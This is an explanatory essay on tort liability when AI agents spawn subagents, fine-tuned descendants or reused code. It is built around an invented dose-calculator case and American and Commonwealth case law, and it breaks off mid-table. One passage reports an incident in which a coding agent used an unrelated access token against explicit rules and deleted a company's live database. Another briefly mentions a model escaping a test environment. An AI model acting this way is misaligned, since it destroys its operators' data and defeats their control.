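# Liability for harm when AI agents create other AI agents

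## How AI agents create other agents, and what an injured person must prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Agents now start other agents and give them part of the work. Companies also retrain one another's models, and programmers build on code that AI systems wrote. When a product made in one of these ways injures somebody, several companies and several automated decisions may lie between the firm that trained the original model and the injury.

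Liability is the legal obligation to pay for such an injury. In the United States it comes mainly from tort law, a set of rules, mostly state law and mostly made by judges, that lets an injured person claim money from whoever is responsible. In the European Union, an important source is a directive on defective products, which each member state turns into national law. Both developed around injuries with few steps between the cause and the harm, such as a crash caused by a careless driver or by a brake that was already cracked when it left the factory.

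### Subagents, descendant models and reused code

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts and gives them to subagents, which are agents it creates or calls. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main agent starts a subagent with a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. The main agent may then send it more work. In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues switched delegation on with a single sentence. A user who types that sentence leaves the main agent to decide whether to start any subagents, how many to start, how to divide the work and how to check the results.

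Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product, can delegate to subagents without the user asking it to. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the model delegates when a task matches the description of an available subagent. By default, subagents can create further subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. Up to twenty can run at once, and there is no cap on the total over a session.

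According to the same documentation, a new subagent normally starts without the user's conversation. It works from a summary that the parent agent writes, usually together with the project's standing instructions, though two of the built-in types skip most of those instructions. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach the subagent. This probably matters more for liability than the numbers above, because a warning that a customer gave to the main agent may never have reached the subagent that did the damage.

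AI agents are increasingly able to create other agents without being asked. In May 2026, Codex created subagents only when a user explicitly asked, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. According to newer OpenAI documentation, instructions in a project's files can also trigger delegation, and ChatGPT's Ultra setting, open to eligible accounts, lets the model delegate without any request. In March, the software developer Willison (2026) had already described subagents as widely supported across coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and finds designs ranging from Aider, which deliberately works alone, to Claude Code, whose agents can create agents that create agents.

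Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly users by June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. That figure counts agents regardless of who or what started them, so it is only indirect evidence of how often agents create other agents.

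It is unclear whether delegation is worth its cost, which could matter if a court has to consider whether a careful company would have allowed it. Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly drawn programming tasks, programs built with parallel subagents passed more of the hidden tests than those built by one agent working alone, by roughly one to five percentage points, but a run could cost almost four times as much. The gain was larger on hard tasks. They also found that dividing a program into modules can break it where the modules depend on one another. A fault can therefore lie in how two subagents' work fits together, even if neither piece is faulty on its own.

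Subagents can also come from different companies. Docker gives an example configuration for its agent software that uses both an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and Cursor, a coding product, lets users pick a different model for each subagent. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) is a common format that lets one agent find another, possibly in a different organisation, and ask it to do work. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes that agents using A2A publish what they can do but need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts. This lets companies cooperate without opening up their systems, but it also makes failures harder to debug and liability harder to assign.

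A subagent usually ends when its task does, and creating one leaves the underlying model unchanged. A descendant model, which someone makes by altering or imitating an existing model, lasts longer. Fine-tuning, the most familiar method, trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Distillation trains a new model, often a smaller one, to reproduce an older model's outputs. The original general model is called the base model. A descendant may inherit a flaw from the base model, lose one of its safeguards, or develop a new fault. Each possibility suggests a different defendant, and someone who knows only that the descendant failed does not yet know which one occurred.

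AI-written code can cause harm when no model is running. An agent writes software, people copy it or build on it, and a fault surfaces months later in a product whose maker may never have used an AI agent. Agents already write a large volume of code. Amplifying (2026) tracks coding agents through the labels they leave on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). It counted about 514,000 pull requests a week from Claude Code in August 2026, up from 7,700 a week the previous September. Claude Code's label appeared on 18% of the 600 most recent public pull requests in its sample. These figures are minimums because one common way of merging changes removes the label. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with some coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

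Other software depends on some of this code. Lyu and colleagues mention a project in which 16 Claude agents, working in parallel, wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the C programming language. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, so an error in one can pass into every program built with it.

### The parties, and why the AI system is not one of them

The people and companies in these chains fill five roles. The developer trains the base model. The modifier makes a descendant model from someone else's model. The deployer puts an agent to work, and the user gives it instructions. An outside service provider supplies a model, agent or tool that the deployer's agent uses while it works. One company may hold several of these roles, and a modifier can be a single hobbyist.

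Lists of defendants tend to omit the outside service provider. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan observes that discussions of AI liability usually assume one developer, one deployer and one user. Her counterexample is an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z. No human chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Most systems record the handoffs too poorly for anyone to find out afterwards.

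An injured person cannot sue the AI agent itself, because a defendant must be a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and owe duties. Human beings and corporations are legal persons. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system counts as property. Idaho and Utah have statutes that expressly deny AI systems personhood, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law. The law treats animals similarly, so a person bitten by a dog sues its owner or keeper.

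Mukherjee and Chang illustrate the difficulty with the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates subagents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material for the report. Nobody can sue any of these agents, so a claim has to be against a person or a company. Mukherjee and Chang argue that each person involved can say they could not foresee the harm because the agents acted autonomously.

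Since January 1, 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the statute does not determine who must pay. Srinivasan points out that it does not settle the liability of three companies whose systems interact, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, finds that it leaves open how users and developers should share responsibility.

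### What the injured person must prove

Negligence, the ordinary tort claim, means carelessness that causes harm. The injured person, as plaintiff, must prove that each of five things about a defendant is more likely than not true. If the plaintiff fails to prove even one, the claim against that defendant fails.

The defendant must first have owed the plaintiff a duty of reasonable care. This is often easy to establish for physical injuries. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, recognises such a duty for anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position. A bad outcome alone does not establish breach, since careful people also have accidents.

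Cause in fact means the harm would not have happened without the careless conduct. If a company skipped a test, but the test would have missed the fault anyway, skipping it did not cause the injury.

Scope of liability, which many courts call proximate cause, limits the harms for which a careless party must pay. The usual test is whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Lawyers often use the example of a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. The hunter must pay if the child shoots someone, because that risk is what made the act careless, but not if the child drops the gun and breaks a friend's toe. A court may also treat a later event as ending the earlier party's responsibility if the event is independent enough of the original carelessness. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause.

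The fifth element is damage, meaning an actual injury or loss. If someone catches a faulty program before it causes harm, no one has a negligence claim, however reckless its maker was.

In a strict product liability claim, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless, so even a manufacturer that took every precaution is liable. American courts are less strict in practice than the name suggests, because they often decide whether a design was defective by comparing it with a reasonable alternative. It is also unclear whether software counts as a product, because the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law defines a product chiefly as tangible property, and a model or a piece of code does not fit that definition easily.

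Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. An employer pays when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised with great care. The plaintiff must still prove that the employee did wrong and that the employee's relationship with the employer is one that creates vicarious liability. An AI agent is not an employee, and because it owes no legal duties, it is unclear whether it can commit a legal wrong.

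Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full award from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose a jury awards $1,000,000 and puts 70% of the blame on a bankrupt company and 30% on a solvent one. The injured person can collect the full $1,000,000 from the solvent company, which then has a claim against the bankrupt one that is probably worthless. If each company owes only its own share, the injured person gets $300,000. States differ on which rule applies. Yao remarks that tort law has long had such tools for spreading responsibility, but that the debate about AI has made little use of them, partly because there is no settled method for working out the shares.

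### The dose-calculator case

The following case is invented. Company A trains a base model. Company B fine-tunes it. Company C builds an agent on B's model and sells it. Company D, a maker of medical software, asks C's agent to update a dose calculator, a program that hospital staff use to work out how much of a drug to give. The agent divides the job among several subagents that it creates. One of them, which runs on company E's model, writes faulty code. D releases the update with the faulty code in it. A hospital installs the update, and a patient suffers an injury for which full compensation would be $1,000,000.

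A is the developer, B is the modifier and E is the outside service provider. D is the deployer because it put the agent to work, and the engineer at D who typed the request is the user. C's role is less clear. It sells the agent as a manufacturer sells a machine, but Srinivasan describes the deployer as the company that integrates an AI system and the user as the one who directs it. Under those descriptions, C would be the deployer and D the user. A statute that puts a duty on "deployers" would have to specify whether the term covers companies in C's position or D's.

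E's model, not A's or B's, produced the faulty code, possibly without any sign that it was for a medical product. A and B contributed to the orchestrator, which divided the task, wrote the subagent's instructions and accepted its output. A patient who sues A or B therefore has to connect the injury to something the orchestrator did or failed to do.

Who pays could depend on several open facts. These include whether an engineer at D read and tested the code or nobody did, and whether D's request mentioned that patients' safety depended on the result. It could also matter whether C approved E's model in advance or the agent picked it from a long list, and whether records of the agents' exchanges survive or C deleted them after thirty days.

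| Link in the chain | Question |
|---|---|
| A trains the base model | Must the maker of a general-purpose model pay for harm done by products that other companies build on it? |
| B fine-tunes the model | How much must B change before responsibility for the model's behaviour passes from A to B? |
| C sells the agent | Does C answer for subagents that it did not design and that run on another company's model? |
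| The agent delegates to a subagent on E's model | If the choice of model or the instructions were poor, whose carelessness was that, given that no person made the choice? |
| E's model writes the faulty code | Does E owe care to a patient when it may not have known the purpose of the code? |
| D requests and releases the update | Does D pay only if it was careless in checking the code, or for the agent's mistakes however careful it was? |
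| The hospital installs the update | Does the hospital's own decision, or its failure to notice wrong doses, end the responsibility of anyone before it? |
| The patient sues | How can the patient prove which link failed, and who pays if the responsible company has no money? |

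## Holding the deployer responsible for every agent its agent creates

One way to solve the patient's problem is to make the deployer pay for harm caused by any agent its agent creates. D asked for the new dose calculator, so D would owe the patient $1,000,000, even if nobody at D knew that a subagent running on E's model existed.

### Why the deployer

D chose to give the job to an agent. It knew that hospitals would rely on the code, which E may not have known. It could have switched delegation off, repeated its safety rules in a form that reached every subagent, or tested the code before release. D also keeps the money it saves on programmers' wages by using the agent. If D does not pay for the injuries, the injured patients are in effect subsidising that saving.

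On this view, D is liable even if it had never heard of the subagent. Similarly, a hospital group pays for a nurse's carelessness even if no director has ever met the nurse. If one of D's own programmers had carelessly written the same faulty code, D would have to pay as the employer. Excusing D because software did the work would reward it for replacing the programmer. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that, in general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

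The rule would also affect how often companies delegate. Suppose delegating an update saves D $20,000 but adds a 3% chance of a $1,000,000 injury that reasonable testing would miss. The expected harm is $30,000, which is more than D saves. A company liable for every injury would therefore not delegate, but one liable only for carelessness might, because courts usually examine how carefully a company did something and seldom whether it should have done it at all.

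A practical argument also supports holding D responsible. The patient can find D, whose name is on the software. D has a contract with C and can bargain for a promise of repayment, or at least for records. The patient has no contract with C or E and may never learn that E was involved.

### How the law treats human subagents

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) covers subagents in section 3.15. Suppose a warehouse owner asks a property firm to sell the warehouse, and the firm brings in a local broker.

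The firm may appoint the broker only if it has authority to do so. The owner can give that authority expressly, or it can follow from the nature of the job, as when firms of this kind routinely use local brokers. It is also enough if the owner's behaviour leads outsiders reasonably to believe that the firm has the authority. Once appointed, the broker is an agent of both the firm and the owner. Any promise the broker makes to a buyer within that authority binds the owner just as if the firm had made it. The firm is responsible to the owner for what the broker does, so if the broker's misconduct costs the owner money, the owner can claim the loss from the firm.

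An agent is responsible for the mistakes of a subagent it appoints, but not for those of a coagent. When a manager hires a clerk for the company, both are the company's agents, which makes them coagents, and the manager is not personally liable for the clerk's mistakes.

Subagency alone does not make the owner liable for every injury the broker causes. If the broker carelessly knocks a visitor down the warehouse stairs, the visitor's claim against the owner depends mainly on employer liability. This liability covers only wrongs that employees commit within the scope of employment. An employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control how the agent does the work as well as what the agent achieves. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the Restatement's rule that an act falls outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent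 course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who speeds to finish a round is within the scope, even if the employer has forbidden speeding, but a driver who takes the van away for the weekend is probably outside it.

The broker in this example is probably an independent contractor, meaning someone who runs a separate business and decides how to do the work. Someone who hires a contractor is not ordinarily liable for the contractor's carelessness, but is liable for their own carelessness in choosing an incompetent one. The hirer is also liable for some dangerous work, and for some duties that courts consider too important to delegate, even if it chose well.

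### Which of these rules fit software

Read literally, none of them do. A comment in the same Restatement states that a computer program is an instrument of the people who use it and cannot be a principal or an agent. Courts would therefore have to extend the rules by analogy. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, favour this, arguing that attributing an AI system's conduct to a person or company achieves the aims of AI personhood proposals without giving the system legal status. Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), agrees that personhood is unnecessary but points out that an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it whom a court can question or replace. Corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders in that position.

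The rule on authority to appoint carries over fairly well. A company that leaves delegation switched on has permitted its agent to create subagents, much as the warehouse owner permits the firm to use brokers. The rule that outsiders can treat a subagent's act as the principal's also carries over. The appointing agent's duty to answer to the principal, which in human subagency law passes the loss back to that agent, does not. An orchestrator has no money to repay D unless somebody puts it inside a company of its own, so the loss stays with D as the deployer, and D has to rely on its contract with C instead.

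Scope of employment needs adjusting because the Restatement's test depends on what the employee intended. A court could instead ask whether the act was part of carrying out the assigned task. In Ramakrishnan's example, a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange along the way. Treating that fraud as part of the task would stretch the doctrine a long way.

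Many real failures are closer to the job than that. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses. While trying to fix a credential problem in a test environment, a coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database, which took about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. A human employee who did the same would very likely still be within the scope of employment, since the deletion was a bad way of doing assigned work. PocketOS was itself the victim here, but if a customer had sued it, the agent's disobedience should not have been much of a defence.

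The contractor exception is the hardest to apply. A subagent resembles an employee when D's agent creates it and it works on D's files under instructions that D's system can change. E's model looks more like a contractor, because E runs a separate business and decides how its model works. If courts carry the exception over unchanged, D could escape liability for a subagent's mistakes by running it on someone else's model. Holding the deployer responsible for every agent therefore means setting the exception aside, at least where the injured person cannot reasonably find the outside company. The duties that a hirer cannot delegate offer a precedent, but setting the exception aside would extend them.

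Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, prefers to treat agents as tools. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, that talking about agents as if they were people is an attempt to shield companies from liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had described systems as escaping human control, the audit trails later showed the systems following instructions, according to Hennis (2026) in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*.

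These remarks describe an attitude to enforcement and do not change tort law. They also help the patient less than they seem to, because a person who uses a tool carefully is not ordinarily liable when it malfunctions, and the injured person has to seek compensation from its maker. If D's agent is only a tool, and D chose and checked it with care, the natural defendant is C. Treating the agent like an employee is harder on D, since an employer's care is no defence. Ferguson's example also does not cover a tool that does something its user had forbidden, as happened at PocketOS.

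Hennis, who runs a training company, reads the remarks as placing liability on whoever gave the instruction, but then divides that liability. In one example, a sales team lets an agent merge duplicate customer records, and the agent merges two records that belong to different customers. Hennis holds the developer responsible for the faulty merging logic, and the sales team responsible for granting write access without a review step and for giving an untested instruction. This division is sensible, but it differs from a rule that makes the deployer liable for everything.

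### Agents without intentions, and liability without fault

Ayres and Balkin start from a gap in the law. Liability for defamation, hacking or wilful copyright infringement can depend on what the wrongdoer intended. If an AI agent intends nothing, and its user did not know what it was doing, nobody had the required state of mind. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm similarly told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that the main federal hacking statute is a poor fit for autonomous agents because it applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally.

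Ayres and Balkin propose that courts stop looking for a real intention in AI programs. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could measure the program's conduct against an external standard such as reasonable care. The law already treats people this way. A driver who honestly believes that 60 miles an hour is safe on an icy street is still negligent. Ayres and Balkin argue that when the law does require proof of a guilty mind, the reason is usually to protect human freedom, for example so that people are not afraid to speak, and that software has no such freedom to protect.

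Ayres and Balkin then give three routes to a human defendant. A principal can be liable for what an agent does on its behalf. A person or company can be liable for its own failure to train or supervise the program properly. And a company that hosts a program for others can be liable if a reasonable person would know that the program may cause harm. In the dose-calculator case, the first route leads to D, but the others could also reach A, B, C and E. Ayres and Balkin also consider an AI agent that prompts another model, and suggest an approach like product liability for the prompting agent. That would make C's design of the orchestrator important.

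They would hold deployers to the standard that applies to a human doing the same work: reasonable care for most tasks, the highest care for a trustee or financial adviser, and strict liability only where a human would also face it. They also expect the standard to change. In 2024 they thought that users should check what language models tell them, but that some models might one day be reliable enough to depend on.

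Other writers go further and propose making users and developers vicariously liable, so that they pay whenever the system does something that would be a wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan cites Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) as an example. In October 2020 the European Parliament went further still and recommended that operators of high-risk AI systems be liable even if no one was at fault, with a cap of €2 million for death or physical injury. Operators included both the party that controls and benefits from a system's use and the party that supplies continuing technical support, and they would be jointly and severally liable. The Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

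The comparison with human workers does not support a rule as strict as the Parliament's, because employers pay only for their employees' wrongs. Suppose programmers cause five injuries per thousand updates, two of them through carelessness, and agents cause three. If D pays for every injury its agents cause but only for those its programmers cause carelessly, it pays for three injuries when it uses agents and two when it uses programmers. D then has a reason to use programmers, even though they cause more injuries. Supporters of the stricter rule need the earlier argument about how often companies delegate, and arguably they should apply that argument to human programmers too.

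### Two decided disputes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not actually give the discount after travel, as it stated on another page of the website. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

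In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. That is ordinary negligence by the deployer, based on its commercial relationship with a customer. This reasoning is narrower than the claim commentators often cite the case to prove, that companies answer for their AI agents. The case involved no second company's agent, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

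*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company that supplies hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without getting one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither order decided whether the software discriminated.

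The agent in *Mobley* is a corporation, so the judge did not have to treat software as an agent. The theory extends liability from the deployers to their supplier. In the dose-calculator case, it would do more to help a patient sue C than sue D. It also depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, which has no counterpart in an ordinary injury claim.

### When no human chose the subagent

Srinivasan objects that employer liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. She argues that this chain of authority breaks when one company's agent selects another company's agent mid-task.

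This is a stricter requirement than employer liability imposes. An employer can be liable for an act it didn't approve or even know about, if the act was part of the job. Section 3.15 doesn't require the warehouse owner to approve the particular broker either. General permission to appoint brokers is enough, and D gave comparable permission if it let its agent choose from a list of outside models.

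The objection is stronger when the deployer gave no such permission. Some products delegate by default, and a customer may never have seen the setting. If C decided that its agent could call outside models and did not tell D, treating D as having authorised E's involvement is artificial. A court could still hold D responsible, but its reasons would be that D benefited from the work and that the patient needs someone to sue. Srinivasan's objection also still applies when D later tries to recover its money, because D may know that it must pay but be unable to show which company's agent made the mistake.

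### What counts as negligence by a machine

Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in finding that an AI agent did wrong when it does something like hiring a hitman. He argues, contrary to Ayres and Balkin, that an agent that pursues goals can have an intention in the relevant sense. Carelessness is harder to establish. If a model produces a wrong diagnosis with no intelligible reasoning behind it, a court cannot judge whether the model weighed the risks sensibly.

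Some scholars suggest comparing error rates instead, so that a diagnostic model is negligent if it does worse than competent doctors. Ramakrishnan replies that this becomes circular once nearly all competent doctors use the same model, because its error rate is then the profession's error rate. A general-purpose agent, such as an assistant that runs a whole house and causes a fire that destroys it, may have no human equivalent to compare it with. Comparing it with other agents raises further questions, such as whether to compare models or complete systems with many agents.

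Negligence is relatively easy to judge in programming. Programmers have tests, written requirements and long experience of common mistakes, so an expert witness can say whether a competent programmer would have mixed up milligrams and micrograms. That comparison will become less useful as agents take over the work, but courts need not accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most of the industry did without them. Courts defer more to professional custom in medicine, the field of Ramakrishnan's example.

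Another objection applies closely to teams of subagents. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who reveals suicidal thoughts to one model and a week later asks a second model, from the same developer, for the heights of nearby tall buildings. The second model did not know about the first conversation, so it was not careless, and the developer avoids vicarious liability because of how it divided its product. The same could happen with an orchestrator that knows about the patients and a subagent that does not. Ramakrishnan considers treating the models as one agent but finds this strained. Doing so seems less strained when all the agents are working on one task for one customer. If they were treated separately, a deployer could reduce its liability by splitting work into pieces too small for any agent to recognize the risk.

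Several of his other criticisms concern developers and apply less strongly to deployers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download no longer controls it, so the model hardly acts on the developer's behalf, whereas D controlled its agent throughout.

Ramakrishnan also concedes an advantage to vicarious liability. Negligence law gives strangers little protection against purely financial loss, so someone an AI agent defrauds may have no claim against a careless developer. Moffatt recovered a financial loss because he was Air Canada's customer, and a stranger might well have failed. Similar gaps exist for emotional distress and for wrongful detention, for instance by a shop's automated security system. Ramakrishnan calls these gaps remedial black holes. Making a company liable for its agent's "intentional torts", such as fraud, would close many of them. It would not make a careless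 testing firm or data supplier liable, because the agent does not act on their behalf. This is a strong argument for the deployer rule when the wrong looks deliberate. It does not apply to the hospital patient, because negligence law already covers physical injury.

### The dose-calculator case

If deployers must pay even when they are not at fault, D owes the patient $1,000,000. The patient must prove that the code that D released caused the injury, but does not have to prove which agent wrote it or why.

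Under the version modelled on employer liability, the patient must also show that the agents' work fell below what a competent programmer would have produced. That should be possible if the fault is a recognisable programming error. Updating the calculator was the assigned task, so the work was clearly within scope. D's best argument is that E was an independent contractor, but it is fairly weak because the orchestrator, working for D, wrote the subagent's instructions and accepted its code. D's own agent was careless if it left the medical purpose out of those instructions after D had mentioned it. If D never mentioned it, the patient can blame D directly.

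D then has to recover what it can from C under their contract, and if C's terms exclude liability for generated code, D probably bears the loss. If D has only $300,000 and no insurance, the patient doesn't get the other $700,000 under this rule, even if C approved E's model without testing it. To collect the rest, the patient needs a claim against one of the other companies for something it did wrong.

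## Negligence: following carelessness along the chain

Negligence law can supply that claim. An injured person may sue any company whose carelessness contributed to the injury, even if other companies were careless too. If A tested its model badly and C approved E's model without checking it, D's carelessness in releasing the code does not automatically free A or C from liability.

### The case for ordinary negligence

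Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding the developers of general-purpose models liable. Negligence law clearly applies already, whereas no state court has settled whether software is a product. Negligence can also cover harm that a developer causes by guarding a model's weights so poorly that someone steals them, by giving the weights away, or by running an unreleased model that escapes from its test environment. Product liability would miss many of these cases because it usually depends on a commercial sale.

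A negligence rule also takes account of benefits that the developer isn't paid for. Suppose a model helps security teams protect software used by millions of people. The developer collects a small fee from the teams but nothing from the software's users. If it had to pay for every injury the model caused, including those that no sensible precaution would have prevented, it might withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had omitted a precaution worth taking.

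Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to close some of the gaps that make vicarious liability attractive. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit what would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as fraud. He finds support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster. The loss was purely financial, but the bank allegedly knew or should have known that this employee was likely to commit fraud. A developer is even closer to its agent, since it made the agent rather than hiring it. Unlike an employer held vicariously liable, though, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing.

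Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also rejects the idea that AI is too strange for ordinary tort law. He says a software developer has two duties: to make the system reliable, and to tell deployers how to use it reliably and warn them about its errors. Neither duty requires perfection, because at some point further training costs more than it is worth. A single accuracy score may not show whether a developer has met the first duty, because missing a tumour usually does more damage than raising a false alarm, and a coding model's mistakes matter more in a dose calculator than in a game.

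Herbosch thinks existing negligence law can hold developers liable, but his ideal rule is strict liability for developers, with exceptions where a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice to take the risk or where much of the benefit goes to the public.

### From Palsgraf to the Restatement

Courts worked out the scope of liability in a series of odd accidents.

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package out of the passenger's arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Judge Cardozo reasoned that the railroad owed a duty only to people whom the guard's act foreseeably endangered, and nobody could have seen that the package was a danger to her. Judge Andrews, in dissent, thought everyone owes a duty of care to people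 in general, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote.

The disagreement still matters because judges decide whether a duty exists, so a defendant that wins on this point may never face a jury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reports that most state courts still consider foreseeability when they decide on duty. Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have stopped doing so, as the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends. The hospital patient easily passes Cardozo's test against D, since patients are the people a bad dose calculator endangers. Against A, the patient would have to argue that a company selling a model that writes software endangers the people who depend on that software. Although that group is very large, it is still foreseeable.

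In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, hot metal set it alight, and the fire damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, therefore rejected the claim for the fire, even though it was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf. In a later case about the same fire, the owners of two damaged ships produced evidence that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have recognised a slight risk of fire. The Privy Council held the operator liable because the risk, though slight, was easy to avoid and there was no good reason to run it.

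In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them, aged eight. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in the boy's favour even though the explosion was unforeseeable. Burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could reach them, and it didn't matter that the lamp had burned this child in a surprising way.

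Together, these two cases require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events that caused it. Neither case binds American courts, but they apply a similar test. They ask whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk", in the words of a Connecticut case that Abungu quotes. Abungu warns that an unexpected chain of events can still defeat a claim, though the injured side won in the two strangest examples that Abungu cites. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it crashed again and hurt a passenger. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed someone while workers were removing the taxi.

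Section 29 of the Restatement states the rule more usefully, limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. The earlier example of the hunter who gives a child a loaded gun illustrates this rule. A court identifies the precaution the defendant should have taken and the dangers that made it necessary, then asks whether the injury came from one of those dangers.

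### Can an agent's decision be a superseding cause?

Section 34 applies the same test when something else, such as a storm or another person's act, also contributes to the harm. The earlier party remains liable if the later event was one of the risks that made its conduct careless. A landlord who fails to secure an underground garage may have to pay a tenant who is attacked there by an intruder, even though the attack was a deliberate crime. But in *Akins v. District of Columbia* (1987), a court refused to hold a computer manufacturer liable for an assault by a criminal released early from prison because of a computer error. The manufacturer's negligence had allowed the error, but the court considered the assault too remote.

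In the dose-calculator case, A might argue that the orchestrator decided by itself to use E's model and to leave the medical purpose out of the instructions. Whether this decision relieves A of liability depends on what A did wrong. If A carelessly released a model that drops safety instructions when it delegates, the bad delegation cannot be a superseding cause, because a careful developer would have tried to prevent it. Similarly, the child's decision to fire the gun does not relieve the hunter of liability.

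The main reason for an orchestrator to pass on safety instructions and check what comes back is that a subagent may otherwise make mistakes. If A's carelessness made the orchestrator bad at either task, an ordinary coding error by E's model is among the risks A created, even though the error is a separate event and A did not build that model. A would have a better argument that the harm fell outside those risks if an attacker had broken into E's systems and made its model sabotage medical software, since better instructions don't normally protect against sabotage.

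Companies may also try to blame the people who use their systems, as Tesla did after an accident involving a partly automated car. Herbosch expects this argument to fail in most AI cases, because making someone else's negligence possible can itself be negligent. He adds that if it succeeded, developers would have a reason to design systems that make the deployer's mistakes conspicuous rather than systems that make harm less likely. On this view, D's failure to test the code would reduce A's share of the blame but would not usually eliminate it.

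### Three ways to describe the same injury

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Abungu observes that plaintiffs will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will point to the particular chain of events. If the faulty code confused milligrams with micrograms, for example, a lawyer could describe the patient's injury in at least three ways.

| Description | A, developer | C, seller of the agent | D, deployer | E, outside provider |
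|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: software written by an AI agent may contain a fault that injures someone | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Foreseeable |
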